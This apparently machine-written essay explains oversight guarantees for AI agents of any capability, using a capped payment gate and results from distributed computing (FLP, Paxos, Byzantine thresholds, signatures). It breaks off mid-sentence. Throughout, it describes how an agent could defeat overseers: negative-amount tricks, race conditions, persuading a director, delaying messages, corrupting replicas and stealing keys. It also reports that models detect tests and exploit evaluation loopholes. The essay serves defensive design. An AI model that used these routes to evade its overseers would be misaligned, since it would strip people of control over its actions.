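# AI Oversight Guarantees That Hold for Agents of Any Capability

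## What would it mean for oversight to hold against an agent of any capability?

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that answers questions and also takes actions, such as running code, sending messages and buying things. AI oversight means keeping such agents within bounds. The overseer is the group of people, ordinary programs and trusted AI models that do this, and the monitored agent is the AI system they watch. An oversight protocol is the fixed set of rules the overseer uses to check, limit or approve what the agent says and does.

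Much of the present confidence in oversight depends on what agents cannot yet do. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (roughly, pursuing aims their developer did not intend). Three reviewers from the evaluation group METR agreed as a best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on safeguards or alignment training, so their argument will stop holding as capabilities grow.

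Distributed computing is the theory of machines that cooperate over unreliable networks. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (Aspnes, 2026) explains that researchers in this field look for proofs because late messages, sudden failures and malicious machines make large systems hard to test adequately. In such a proof, the adversary is whatever chooses the worst behaviour that the model allows, and it may represent a burglar, a broken cable or bad luck. Whether oversight of AI agents can have guarantees of this kind depends first on what they would assert.

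### A gate with a daily cap

Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers. The agent has no bank password and can only send requests to a small program, the gate. Each request must consist of a payee from an approved list and a positive whole number of pounds. The gate keeps a running total $S$ of what it has paid since midnight. When a request for $a$ pounds arrives, the gate refuses it if $S + a$ exceeds a cap of £10,000. Otherwise it adds $a$ to $S$ and pays.

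The bad event is that more than £10,000 leaves the account in a day. To prove that this never happens, we start at midnight, when $S$ is zero. Each request either leaves $S$ unchanged or raises it to a value that the gate has just checked against the cap, so $S$ stays at or below 10,000 after any number of requests. Aspnes calls this kind of fact an invariant, meaning that it is true at the start and every step preserves it. The proof assumes nothing about the agent's intelligence or motives.

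If the type allowed negative amounts, however, the agent could request −£9,000, for which a carelessly written gate would lower $S$ by £9,000, and then request £19,000. The proof also covers only the written property. An agent can spend £10,000 at 11:59 pm and another £10,000 at 12:01 am without exceeding the daily cap, which the finance director probably didn't intend to allow. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026), which proves properties of the software between an AI and the world, lists this gap between the written policy and the intended one among the ways a verified system can still fail.

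### The order of the quantifiers

In symbols, the guarantee is

$$\exists P \;\; \forall A : \quad \Pr[\text{bad event when } P \text{ runs with } A] \le \varepsilon .$$

A guarantee is capability-independent if it has the form "there is a protocol $P$ such that, for every agent strategy $A$, the bad event has probability at most $\varepsilon$." A strategy is a complete rule for what the agent sends next, given everything it has seen so far. The guarantee doesn't depend on the agent's capability because it covers every strategy, however hard that strategy is to find. For the daily cap, $\varepsilon$ is zero.

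$P$ comes first, so the agent may tailor its strategy to the protocol. With the order reversed, the statement would be that for every agent some protocol contains it, which is worth very little, since the overseer would have to know which agent it had. (Against an agent that steals only on Tuesdays, closing on Tuesdays will do.)

A protocol that relies on chance has a positive $\varepsilon$. Suppose the gate allows a payment above the cap if the request carries a six-digit code, which the gate draws at random and shows only to the finance director. An agent that has not seen the code has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing it on the first try, and no amount of thinking improves that chance. Because the agent can guess again, the gate has to lock after, say, three wrong codes, which limits the chance to three in a million. If the gate draws a new code every day for ten years, the total chance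 rises to about one per cent, and this total for the whole run is the $\varepsilon$ that matters.

Testing can show only that oversight holds against the strategies the testers tried, which is much weaker than showing that it holds against every strategy. The careless gate will pass ten thousand trial runs if none of them includes a negative amount. An AI agent may also notice that it is being tested, a problem that a gate's programmer does not usually face. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models distinguish test settings from real deployment more commonly than they used to, and that they exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

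Moon and Varshney rank guarantees by the scenarios they cover. Empirical guarantees cover a finite set of tested inputs, distributional ones cover inputs drawn from a specified distribution, and universal ones cover every action the agent could take. They put red teaming (paid attempts to make a system misbehave) at the empirical level, and training methods at the distributional level at best. The ranking reflects only the breadth of strategies covered, so a universal guarantee about a daily cap ranks above a fallible test of honesty, even though only the test provides evidence about whether the agent is honest.

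Cryptographers usually require a scheme to be secure only against "every efficient strategy". In lecture notes from Brown University, a scheme is $(t, \varepsilon)$-secure if any adversary that runs for time at most $t$ breaks it with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Suppose the gate required the director's digital signature instead of the six-digit code. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of a private key can feasibly produce one. An agent with unlimited computing power could still try candidate signatures until one passed the check. This gate therefore needs a bounded-adversary assumption, a premise that the agent cannot compute, find or do something that is possible in principle. The Brown notes raise Moore's law as a problem for any fixed $t$, since a computation that takes fifteen years today will take fewer on later machines. An agent that invents better algorithms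 would also put the assumption at risk.

The version that considers only efficient adversaries is still defensible, because cryptographers can obtain only a few positive results against an unbounded adversary, such as perfect encryption with a key that nobody uses twice (Villar 2024, *Cryptology*).

### Unbounded in what?

"An agent of any capability" runs together several powers, and the gate responds differently to each.

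Distributed computing assumes unlimited computation from the outset. In Aspnes's basic model, a process may apply any mathematical function to what it has received. It could even solve the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which no program can do in general) between receiving a message and answering it. Aspnes partly justifies this assumption by noting that a computer can do a huge amount of work in the milliseconds a message spends on a network. The daily cap still holds against such an agent, but the signature does not. In most proofs, an "unbounded agent" has unlimited computation but can act only through the channels the model gives it.

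An agent might be able to compute anything and still not know tomorrow's code. In 1949, *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* analysed ciphers against an enemy with unlimited time and manpower, and assumed that this enemy knows the whole system except the key. Shannon called this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic". He defined perfect secrecy to mean that intercepting a message leaves the enemy's probabilities for its content unchanged, and showed that it is possible but requires at least as many possible keys as messages. This guarantee, one of the best-known against an unlimited enemy, also depends on the enemy not intercepting the key, which Shannon assumed would be sent by a secure route, "for example by messenger".

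A result can depend heavily on how much the adversary sees, even when its computing power is fixed. Aspnes distinguishes two kinds of adversary. An adaptive adversary sees everything that has happened so far, including private coin flips, but cannot predict future flips. An oblivious adversary fixes the order of events in advance and observes nothing. When $n$ processes use random choices to agree on a value, an adaptive adversary can force any protocol to take on the order of $n^2$ steps in total, while a known protocol needs only about $\log \log n$ expected steps per process against an oblivious one.

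The scheduler is the adversary that decides the order and delay of steps and messages. Suppose two requests for £10,000 reach the gate together, and the gate checks both at once. Each check reads $S = 0$, both pass, and £20,000 leaves. The gate can fix this by reading, comparing and updating in a single indivisible step. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a similar mechanism, which gives each approved AI-generated transfer a single-use permit. In each of 100 trials, 32 simultaneous attempts were made to use the same permit, and exactly one succeeded. Wu, Zhang and colleagues, who work for a security vendor, do not present these results as a proof of correctness.

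A scheduler can also stop a system from making progress without causing any forbidden event. By the FLP theorem, for example, no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement when messages can take arbitrarily long and even one process may crash.

An agent's skill at persuasion matters once a person can change the rules. Suppose the director can raise the cap on request and the agent can write to the director. Whether the bad event happens then depends on how the director responds to what the agent writes, and nobody has a model of human responses that covers all possible texts. Moon and Varshney leave resistance to persuasion outside their method for a similar reason: it depends on what the agent's words mean, and their proofs cover only typed actions. The overseer can still limit the damage without understanding the director. If the gate's code forbids any cap above £20,000, no letter,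 however persuasive, can get the cap raised past that amount. The drawback is that the company cannot send £25,000 even when it urgently needs to.

A gate cannot guarantee oversight of an agent with the physical reach to bypass it. An agent that can rewrite the gate's memory, or get the bank password some other way, doesn't need to send requests. Designers also misjudge which routes exist. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that, in four incidents during cybersecurity tests, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given Claude access to the open internet.

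### What every model has to fix

If the agent has all of these powers without limit, then whatever protocol the overseer picks, some strategy brings about the bad event directly, by overwriting $S$ or by bypassing the gate to reach the bank. The statement "there is a protocol such that, for every strategy..." is then trivially false. Every true guarantee therefore covers only a restricted set of strategies, which the channels in the model determine. Moon and Varshney, for example, define an agent as any function from past events to actions of a declared type. This definition puts no limit on the agent's intelligence and restricts only the type of its actions.

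To apply the result to a real system, they must also assume that every external effect available to the agent passes through the interface they modelled, a premise they call effect exclusivity. Wu and colleagues likewise leave it to whoever deploys their scheme to ensure that no path bypasses the check.

Premises like these belong to the trusted base, everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. The gate's trusted base excludes the agent but includes the gate's code, the parser that turns the agent's output into typed requests, the clock used to determine when midnight is, the hardware, and the bank's refusal to take orders from anyone else. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) also leaves the agent out of the trusted base. It proposes using a compiler to limit what a piece of code can do, regardless of who or what wrote it.

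Moon and Varshney argue that their remaining premise, that the specification matches the running system, does not weaken as models become more capable. This is true of the theorem, which covers the same set of strategies however capable the agent is, but it understates the risk in deployment. By their own account, a serious flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, went undiscovered for nearly a decade. An agent that is better at finding flaws is more likely to find one that lets it act outside the model, so the agent's capability still matters through flaws in the trusted base. The overseer still benefits, because it has a fairly short list of components to defend instead of an open-ended question about the agent's mind.

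### Safe and useless

An even simpler gate refuses everything. It satisfies the cap against every agent and needs no clock. Explaining its flaw requires a distinction that Alpern and Schneider (1985) made precise in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences.

A safety property requires that a specified bad event never happens. Formally, if a run $\sigma$ violates the property $P$, then there is some finite point $i$ after which no continuation $\beta$ can repair it:

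$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\, \forall \beta : \; \sigma_i \beta \notin P ,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the first $i$ states of the run. The daily cap is like this. Once £10,001 has gone out, no later good conduct changes the fact. A liveness property requires that something useful eventually happens, and its mark is that no finite beginning $\alpha$ is ever hopeless:

$$\forall \alpha \;\, \exists \beta : \; \alpha \beta \in P .$$

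"The gate eventually pays every request that fits under the cap" is a liveness property, at least as long as there is always another day with a fresh allowance. Alpern and Schneider point out that a safety property can never require that something eventually happens, which is why the gate that always refuses passes. They also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. So a full specification of the gate's job has a safety part, which constant refusal satisfies, and a liveness part, which constant refusal fails unless the job is only to prevent things.

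"Eventually" is too weak a guarantee for a supplier waiting for money, and a company would rather have "within an hour". Under these definitions, a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, because a missed deadline can be identified and cannot be undone. It also makes the requirement much harder to guarantee, since a scheduler that can delay messages for two hours can force a missed deadline.

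Abstention is a protocol's choice to give no output. In proofs, it usually counts as safe but not useful. The lock on the six-digit code is an example. After three wrong codes, the gate stops accepting any, which protects the money but also lets a hostile agent lock out the director at any time. A value of $\varepsilon$ is hard to judge without knowing how many good payments the protocol blocks to achieve it.

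A protocol in which one party tries to convince another of a claim should have two properties, completeness and soundness. Suppose an agent has to convince a checker that an invoice is genuine. Completeness means that an honest party with a true claim can get it accepted. Soundness means that the checker rejects a false claim with at least a stated probability. A gate that refuses everything has perfect soundness but no completeness. For soundness to be independent of capability, it must hold for every strategy the agent might use to defend the claim. Completeness requires only that some honest strategy works, because no protocol can compel a hostile agent to submit the company's genuine invoices.

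## What does the FLP theorem rule out, and does it apply to AI oversight?

If the payment gate's machine fails, no supplier gets paid. Suppose the company therefore runs three copies in different cities so that payments can continue when any one is down. The copies have to agree on which requests went through, or their running totals will diverge and they will no longer be able to enforce the cap. Computer scientists call this the consensus problem. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) proved the FLP theorem, which limits every deterministic protocol for this problem.

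### The exact statement

Each of $N \ge 2$ processes starts with one bit, say 1 for "pay" and 0 for "refuse". The processes exchange messages, and each may at some point decide on 0 or 1, after which it cannot change its mind. The protocol must meet three conditions:

- Agreement: no two processes decide differently.
- Non-triviality: both decisions are possible, though perhaps from different starting bits. This excludes a protocol that always refuses.
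- Termination: some process eventually decides, in every run where at most one process stops and every message to a working process eventually arrives.

No deterministic protocol guarantees agreement, termination and non-triviality together, so any non-trivial protocol that guarantees agreement has a run in which it never reaches a decision. Agreement is a safety property, and termination is a liveness property.

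In most other respects the model is generous to the protocol. Nobody lies, and every message arrives uncorrupted and exactly once, though it may take arbitrarily long and arrive out of order. A process may have infinitely many internal states, and it can send a message to all the others in one indivisible step. What the processes lack is a clock. Without timeouts, a process that has died looks exactly like one that is slow. The obstacle is missing information, so faster or cleverer overseers don't help. (Undecidability, which limits what any program can determine about arbitrary programs, is a different kind of impossibility.)

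Suppose the three copies, A, B and C, hold the votes 1, 1 and 0. If each waits for all three votes, a single crash blocks the other two forever. If each waits for only one other vote and pays when both are 1, then A may receive B's vote and pay, while C receives A's vote, which differs from its own, and refuses. More rounds of messages can fix this failure, but by FLP every fix leaves some other way to fail.

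The impossibility also depends on a process being able to stop partway through. Fischer and colleagues give a protocol that always works if a strict majority of processes is alive and the rest were dead from the start.

### How the scheduler postpones the decision

The proof constructs a strategy for the scheduler. A configuration consists of the state of every process and the messages still in transit. It is bivalent if both decisions are still reachable from it, and 0-valent or 1-valent if only one is. Once any process has decided, agreement rules out the other value. To prevent a decision, the scheduler therefore has to keep the configuration bivalent forever while still delivering every message eventually.

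The proof must start from a bivalent configuration, meaning one from which either decision is still possible. Suppose there were none, so that the starting bits alone settled the decision. Since both decisions are possible, and any set of starting bits can be turned into any other by changing one bit at a time, some single change must flip the result. Say that 1, 0, 0 always leads to "refuse" and 1, 1, 0 always leads to "pay". If B crashes before it sends anything, A and C see the same things in both cases, so they must reach the same decision, which is a contradiction.

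Next, the scheduler has to deliver messages while keeping both decisions possible. Let $C$ be a bivalent configuration, and let $e$ be the delivery of the oldest waiting message. The scheduler may deliver other messages before $e$, and the claim is that it can choose them so that the configuration after $e$ is still bivalent.

Suppose that is false, so that $e$ settles the decision whenever it happens. Because both decisions are reachable from $C$, it must settle on 0 at some moments and on 1 at others. Somewhere, then, a single other delivery $e'$ makes the difference. Write $De$ for the configuration that follows when $e$ happens in configuration $D$. For some $D$ and $e'$ (or with 0 and 1 swapped),

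$$De \text{ is 0-valent}, \qquad De'e \text{ is 1-valent}.$$

If $e$ and $e'$ go to different processes, their order makes no difference, so $Dee' = De'e$. That configuration would have to be both 0-valent and 1-valent, which is impossible.

If $e$ and $e'$ both go to the same process $p$, only $p$ is affected by their order. Suppose $p$ stops taking steps at $D$. The others can't wait for it, because it may have crashed, so one of them eventually decides. But if $p$ was only slow, it can still receive $e$, which leads to a 0-valent configuration, or $e'$ and then $e$, which leads to a 1-valent one. Both decisions are then still reachable after a process has decided, which is impossible.

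So the scheduler can keep delivering the oldest message forever while leaving the decision open. Every message arrives, and no process ever fails in this run (*FLP*, University of New Mexico lecture notes, 2025). The possibility of a crash is enough to prevent a decision, because the processes can't wait indefinitely for one that might have crashed.

### Paxos and the endless duel

Paxos is a widely used consensus algorithm that keeps agreement and gives up guaranteed termination. *Paxos Made Simple* (Lamport, 2001) describes a version in which some processes act as proposers and others as acceptors. A proposer first picks a number $n$ and asks a majority of acceptors to promise to reject any proposal numbered below $n$. Each acceptor also reports the highest-numbered proposal it has accepted, if any. If a majority replies, the proposer asks acceptors to accept proposal $n$. It must use the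 value from the highest-numbered proposal in the replies, and may pick its own value only if the replies contain no proposals. A value is chosen once a majority of acceptors has accepted the same proposal.

Agreement follows because any two majorities overlap. Suppose acceptors A and B, out of three, accept "pay Jones £400" as proposal 5. The proposer of number 6 needs replies from two acceptors, so at least one reply comes from A or B. An acceptor that replies to number 6 promises to reject lower-numbered proposals, so this one must have accepted proposal 5 before replying. Its reply therefore includes the payment to Jones, and proposal 6 has to repeat it. The same argument applies to later numbers, and it uses no assumption about timing.

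Paxos does not guarantee termination. Suppose proposer P collects promises for number 1. Before P's request for acceptance arrives, proposer Q collects promises for number 2, so the acceptors ignore P's request. P then collects promises for number 3 before Q's request arrives, so the acceptors ignore Q's request too. A scheduler can keep this going forever by delaying each request for acceptance until the acceptors have promised the rival's next number.

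Lamport's remedy is to elect one proposer as leader and let only the leader make proposals. By FLP, a reliable election must use randomness or real time, such as timeouts. If the election goes wrong, there may be two competing leaders or none, but Paxos still never chooses two values. Aspnes describes a simpler remedy, in which a losing proposer waits a random and increasingly long time before trying again.

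### Assuming something about time

The survey *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus* lists four extensions of the model that make consensus possible: randomness, timing assumptions, failure detectors and stronger synchronisation mechanisms. One such synchronisation mechanism is a shared memory cell that permanently keeps the first value written to it. The copies of the gate could settle every dispute through such a cell, but they would then all depend on it.

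Timing assumptions are closer to how real networks behave, but a protocol can fail if it relies on a guessed limit on message delay. Suppose a designer assumes that no message takes more than a second and treats any late process as faulty. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988) explain in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* that if the guess is too low, the protocol may soon count every process as faulty, and faulty processes are not required to agree.

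They propose two weaker assumptions. Either a maximum delay $\Delta$ exists but nobody knows its value, or $\Delta$ is known but holds only after some unknown moment, the global stabilisation time. Under either one, a protocol can tolerate $t$ crashes if and only if there are at least $2t+1$ processes, so three copies of the gate can survive one crash. (Malicious copies call for a higher number.)

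Dwork and colleagues also show that protocols need the timing assumption only for termination, not for agreement. Suppose a protocol is correct whenever delays eventually settle, but two processes disagree in a run where the delays are chaotic. The disagreement happens at some finite moment, and the delays could still settle afterward. That would give a run that satisfies the assumption and contains a disagreement, which contradicts the protocol's correctness. The argument works because agreement is a safety property.

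Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, separate the timing question from the rest of the protocol. They give each process a failure detector, a component that keeps a list of the processes it suspects of having crashed. The list can be wrong infinitely often. The weakest class of detector they consider has to meet only two conditions:

- After some time, at least one working process permanently suspects each crashed process.
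- After some time, there is at least one working process that no working process suspects.

A detector of this class is enough for consensus if a majority of processes keep working. Chandra, Hadzilacos and Toueg proved in a companion paper that, in a precise sense, no weaker detector is enough.

One way to build a failure detector is to have each process regularly send "I am alive" to all the others. If a process receives nothing from another within the timeout, it adds that process to a list of suspected crashes. If a message arrives later, it removes the process from the list and lengthens the timeout. The detector fails if a scheduler with no limit on delays keeps holding messages past each new timeout. Chandra and Toueg show that even a detector that never stops making mistakes can only keep the processes from deciding, not make them reach conflicting decisions.

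### Tossing coins

Randomness removes the need for any timing assumption. Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, gave a protocol that tolerates $t$ crashes among $N$ processes as long as $N > 2t$. It runs in rounds:

1. Each process sends its current bit to everyone and waits for $N-t$ bits. If more than $N/2$ of them equal $v$, it announces "majority for $v$". Otherwise it announces "no majority".
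2. Each process waits for $N-t$ announcements. If more than $t$ of them name $v$, it decides $v$. If at least one does, it adopts $v$ as its bit. If none does, it tosses a coin for its new bit.

Two different values can't both have more than half the votes, so all majority announcements in a round name the same $v$. If a process receives more than $t$ of these announcements, it decides $v$. Every other process misses at most $t$ announcements, so it receives at least one of these and adopts $v$. In the next round every process has $v$ and decides it. The processes therefore can't disagree, and the coin flips affect only how long the protocol takes.

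Endless runs still exist, but they have probability zero. This holds even against an adaptive adversary, because it cannot predict the next toss. But a run can take a long time, because progress may require many coins to land the same way. The chance of this is one in four with three coins and about one in a trillion with 41. Ben-Or notes that the expected number of rounds may be exponential, although it stays constant if the number of faults is at most proportional to $\sqrt{N}$.

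A full proof that the expected time is finite was hard to find because a scheduler that has seen one process's coin can still choose which messages a slower process reads, and so partly undo a lucky toss. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *Asynchronous Agreement Part Two* (2022), more than fifteen years passed before Aguilera and Toueg proved a bound of order $2^{2n}$ for $n = 2f+1$ processes, of which $f$ may crash. They later published the argument as a separate article, *The correctness proof of Ben-Or's randomized consensus algorithm* (Aguilera and Toueg, 2012).

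### How strong does the scheduler have to be?

An ordinary network is unlikely to keep the endless duel going for long by accident. An agent that controls message delays could try to do so on purpose, so it matters how much computation and information the agent would need.

The FLP proof shows that a bad schedule exists, but not how to find one efficiently. *Obfuscated Consensus* (Aspnes, Dolev and Hendin, 2025) examines how much computation this takes in a related setting, where processes communicate by reading and writing shared memory. Its protocols are wait-free, meaning that each process finishes after $s$ steps of its own, whatever the others do. Because these protocols always terminate, they can't also guarantee agreement. If each process computes for at most time $t$ in total, a scheduler that knows the programs can find a schedule that causes disagreement in time $O(st)$.

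The method is simple. Define a process's preference as the value it would output if it ran alone from now on. The scheduler picks two processes, $p$ and $q$, with opposite preferences, which is easy because a process that runs alone from the start has to output its own input. It then repeats three checks:

1. If $p$'s next operation would leave $q$'s preference unchanged, let $p$ take it.
2. Otherwise, if $q$'s next operation would leave $p$'s preference unchanged, let $q$ take it.
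3. Otherwise, let both go. In this case the operations write to different memory cells and each flips the other process's preference, so the preferences swap and remain opposite.

Each check simulates a process to the end, which takes $O(t)$ time. There are at most $2s$ repetitions, so the total time is $O(st)$. When the two processes finish, they output different values.

Designers can make the search harder by hiding the consequences of each schedule behind a puzzle, as Aspnes and colleagues did in one protocol. The processes first settle on whole numbers between 0 and $2^s$ that differ by at most one. Each then feeds its number into a slow-to-compute function that switches from 0 to 1 at a hidden threshold. They disagree only if the threshold falls between their numbers. An honest process evaluates the function once, while the scheduler has to find the threshold by binary search, which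 takes about $s$ evaluations. The proof relies on an idealised hash function, and the setup takes a lot of work because it has to prepare a separate puzzle for every possible input.

Limiting the scheduler's computation can therefore prevent the attack only if the limit is below about $s$ times what an honest process uses. If an honest process takes 50 steps and a minute of computing, the attack takes about an hour on the same machine. That might stop a trader who has seconds to reorder transactions, which is one of the paper's intended uses. It is a poor basis for overseeing an agent that may have fifty times the hardware. Forging a digital signature, by contrast, can take astronomically more computation than signing.

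Lewko and Lewko (2013), in *On the Complexity of Asynchronous Agreement Against Powerful Adversaries*, studied the opposite extreme, an adversary with unlimited computing power that sees every message and the internal state of every process. It can also erase the memories of up to $t$ processes at a time, and it can choose different processes later. Variants of Ben-Or's protocol still reach agreement against it with probability one, but slowly. Lewko and Lewko proved that when $t$ is a constant fraction of $n$, any protocol that never errs and terminates with probability one needs exponential time against this adversary.

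For ordinary crashes, they proved an exponential bound only for a restricted class of protocols. King and Saia, and later Huang, Pettie and Zhu, found protocols outside that class that need only polynomially many rounds on average, even against an adversary that sees everything and fully controls some of the processes. So an all-seeing scheduler does not by itself make consensus exponentially slow.

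### Overseers that must agree, and overseers that need not

The theorem doesn't apply to a single gate, because there is no other gate whose decision it has to match. Suppose the gate asks the director to approve a payment, waits an hour and refuses if no answer comes. It always reaches a decision. If an agent delays the director's reply past the deadline, the gate refuses the payment. A faulty clock can only make it refuse too early or too late.

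It matters what the gate does when no reply arrives. If it pays unless the director objects within the hour, the agent only has to delay the objection past the hour. But refusing by default protects only where doing nothing is harmless, and if the agent is already running a chemical plant, refusing every action may be the dangerous option.

The theorem matters once the company replaces the single gate with three copies that share one running total. An agent might be able to delay the messages between them, for example by flooding a network they all use. If the copies run Paxos, the agent can hold up payments but cannot exceed the cap. If each copy keeps approving payments alone when it loses contact with the others, the agent can isolate all three and get £10,000 from each.

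A timeout with a default of refusal doesn't guarantee that several parties reach the same outcome. Suppose each copy goes ahead if all approvals reach it within an hour, and refuses otherwise. If the agent lets every approval reach copy A in time but delays one to copy B past the deadline, A goes ahead and B refuses.

It is often better to avoid needing agreement. The company could give each copy its own daily allowance of £3,000. At most £9,000 can then leave in a day, and the copies never have to exchange a message. However, no copy can pay a £5,000 invoice all at once, even on a day when the other allowances go unused. Emergency stops can work the same way. If each of three overseers can cut off the agent alone, delaying the messages between them doesn't prevent a stop. Consensus is necessary only where a split decision would itself do harm.

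Where consensus is necessary, the timing assumptions need closer scrutiny than in ordinary engineering. Engineers can reasonably expect delays from ordinary network faults to settle eventually, because those faults aren't targeted at the protocol, but an agent with influence over the network can keep delays from settling for as long as it likes. *Circumventing the FLP Impossibility Result with Open Atomic Ethernet* (Borrill, 2026), an essay promoting a new kind of network link, argues that FLP is a theorem about one model rather than a law of physics, and that it doesn't apply to links with a known time limit. The logic is sound, but a time limit helps against a hostile agent only if the agent can't interfere with the link, and Borrill concedes that a cut cable still divides the network. For replicated overseers, keeping their network out of the agent's reach probably matters more than the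 choice of consensus algorithm.

Dwork and colleagues' separation of safety from progress carries over to oversight. DISC's *The 2007 Edsger W. Dijkstra Prize in Distributed Computing* (2007), the citation for an award to their paper, credits it with helping people understand that safety can hold at all times, while progress comes in periods of stability. For the gate, the proof of the cap should therefore use no assumption about delays, and only the promise to pay suppliers may depend on the network being stable. The copies can still agree on a bad payment, since consensus guarantees only that they reach the same verdict. If long delays stall payments for a week, the director will be tempted to pay suppliers by hand, so the manual route needs a cap as well.

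## How many corrupted parts can a system tolerate?

So far the copies of the gate could crash or run late, but none sent false messages. An agent that breaks into one copy can make it send "pay" to one neighbour and "refuse" to another. A Byzantine fault is a failure in which a component may behave in any way, including maliciously. In proofs about such faults, one adversary controls all the faulty components and coordinates their behaviour. The fault threshold is the largest number $f$ of faulty components, out of $n$, that a protocol can tolerate.

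### Why three machines are too few

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) put the problem in military terms in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*. A commanding general sends an order to $n-1$ lieutenants, and any of the $n$ may be a traitor. The protocol must meet two conditions:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order that the commander sent.

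In the company's system, the commander could be the director's console, D, and the lieutenants could be two copies of the gate, B and C. Messages arrive within a known time limit, and each machine can identify which neighbour sent a message. But no machine can prove to a third party what it received.

Suppose D tells B to pay, and C tells B that D's order was to refuse. Either C or D is lying, and B cannot tell which. B has to pay, because C may be the liar and D honest. For the same reason, C has to refuse if D tells it to refuse and B reports that D's order was to pay. So if D tells B to pay and C to refuse, B pays and C refuses, which breaks the first condition.

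More rounds of questions don't help. Fischer, Lynch and Merritt later found a short argument that covers protocols of any length. Take two machines of each kind, all running the honest program, and connect them in a ring:

$$D_{\text{pay}} - B - C - D_{\text{refuse}} - B' - C' - D_{\text{pay}}$$

Each machine has one neighbour of each of the other two kinds, so from the inside the ring looks exactly like the ordinary system of three. Now consider three neighbouring pairs:

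- $D_{\text{pay}}$ and $B$ see what they would see if a corrupted C were simulating the other four machines. The console is honest, so $B$ must pay.
- $C$ and $D_{\text{refuse}}$ see what they would see if B were corrupted, so $C$ must refuse.
- $B$ and $C$ see what they would see if the console were corrupted. Both are honest, so they must do the same thing, which contradicts the other two results.

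The adversary in this argument only needs to run four copies of the honest programs, so the attack takes very little computing power. As with the FLP theorem, faster honest machines would not help.

The result extends to larger systems. If $n \le 3f$, the parties can be split into three groups of at most $f$. Three machines could each simulate one group, and a protocol that tolerated $f$ traitors among $n$ would then tolerate one among three. Any protocol without signatures therefore needs

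$$n \ge 3f+1 .$$

Four machines are enough to tolerate one corrupted machine. The console sends its order to three copies, each copy repeats it to the other two, and each obeys the majority of the three orders it has received. If the console is honest, a corrupted copy can falsify only one of the three orders each honest copy receives, so the majority is still correct. If the console is corrupted, all three copies are honest and receive the same three orders, so they reach the same result. Lamport and colleagues also gave a protocol for every larger $f$. Aspnes presents another protocol that reaches $n = 3f+1$, called exponential information gathering because the amount of relayed information grows exponentially with $f$. Later protocols avoid this growth but still need $3f+1$ machines, so tolerating three corrupted machines takes ten.

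### Quorums that overlap in an honest member

The bound of $3f+1$ also comes up in systems that decide by voting. Paxos relies on the member that any two majorities share, and it can fail if that member lies. *Consensus in the Unknown-Participation Message-Adversary Model* (Losa and Gafni, 2023) gives an example with three processors. Two honest processors broadcast different values, and the adversary, speaking for the third, sends each of them its own value back. Each honest processor then sees a two-to-one majority for its own value.

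One remedy is to require larger quorums, where a quorum is any set of parties whose votes are enough for a decision. With $n=4$ and $f=1$, suppose a quorum is any three copies. The protocol can't require all four votes, because the corrupted copy could then block every payment by staying silent. Any two quorums share at least two copies, and at most one of those is corrupted, so at least one honest copy belongs to both. Since an honest copy never votes for two conflicting payments, the system can't approve both.

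For general $n$, $f$ and quorum size $q$, the requirements are

$$q \le n-f \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2q-n \ge f+1 .$$

The left-hand condition lets the honest parties form a quorum by themselves. The right-hand condition ensures that any two quorums share at least one honest party, because two sets of size $q$ share at least $2q-n$ members. Together they give $n \ge 3f+1$ again.

### What signatures change

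Now suppose each machine signs its messages with a private key and the others can check the signatures. The ring argument no longer works, because it requires a corrupted C to simulate a console that signs "refuse", and C doesn't have the console's key.

With unforgeable signatures and a known limit on delays, Lamport and colleagues showed that the generals can tolerate any number of traitors. Dolev and Strong published an efficient protocol in 1983. It runs for $f+1$ rounds:

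1. The console signs its order and sends it to every copy.
2. In round $r$, a copy accepts an order if it carries valid signatures from $r$ different machines, including the console. The copy adds its own signature and, if any rounds remain, sends the order to everyone in the next round.
3. After round $f+1$, a copy that has accepted exactly one order obeys it. Any other copy refuses.

All honest copies end up with the same set of accepted orders. If one of them accepts an order before the last round, it adds its signature and forwards the order, and the others accept it in the next round. If it accepts an order in the last round, the order carries $f+1$ signatures, at least one of them from an honest machine that had already sent the order to everyone. So if a corrupted console signs "pay" for B and "refuse" for C, both copies end up with both orders and refuse.

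The system can tolerate any number of corrupted copies only when the order comes from a single sender. If each copy starts with its own opinion, and the result must match the opinion that the honest copies share, then more than half must be honest. Otherwise, the corrupted copies could give the opposite opinion at least as much support. Similarly, if the bank pays whenever two of three copies tell it to, two corrupted copies can empty the account even if the third follows the protocol.

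The threshold also depends on timing. Dwork and colleagues proved that under partial synchrony, where delays may stay unpredictable for an unknown period, it is $n \ge 3f+1$ even with signatures. Suppose there are three copies, A, B and C, and the agent controls B and can delay messages between A and C. B sends A a signed vote to pay Jones and sends C a signed vote to pay Smith. Neither A nor C can wait to hear from the other, because the other might be the copy that has failed, so A pays Jones and C pays Smith. A and C can later compare the votes and prove that B cheated, but only after both payments have been made.

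Losa and Gafni also point out that an adversary that obtains a private key can sign a message and claim that the owner sent it before the theft. An agent that can steal a key can therefore forge messages without breaking the mathematics behind the signatures.

### Keeping secrets from an unlimited adversary

An agent that takes over the gate can read whatever the gate stores, including the director's six-digit code. Secret sharing avoids keeping the code in one place. Pick a prime number $p$ above a million and a random slope $m$, and give machine $i$, for $i = 1, 2, 3, 4$, the share

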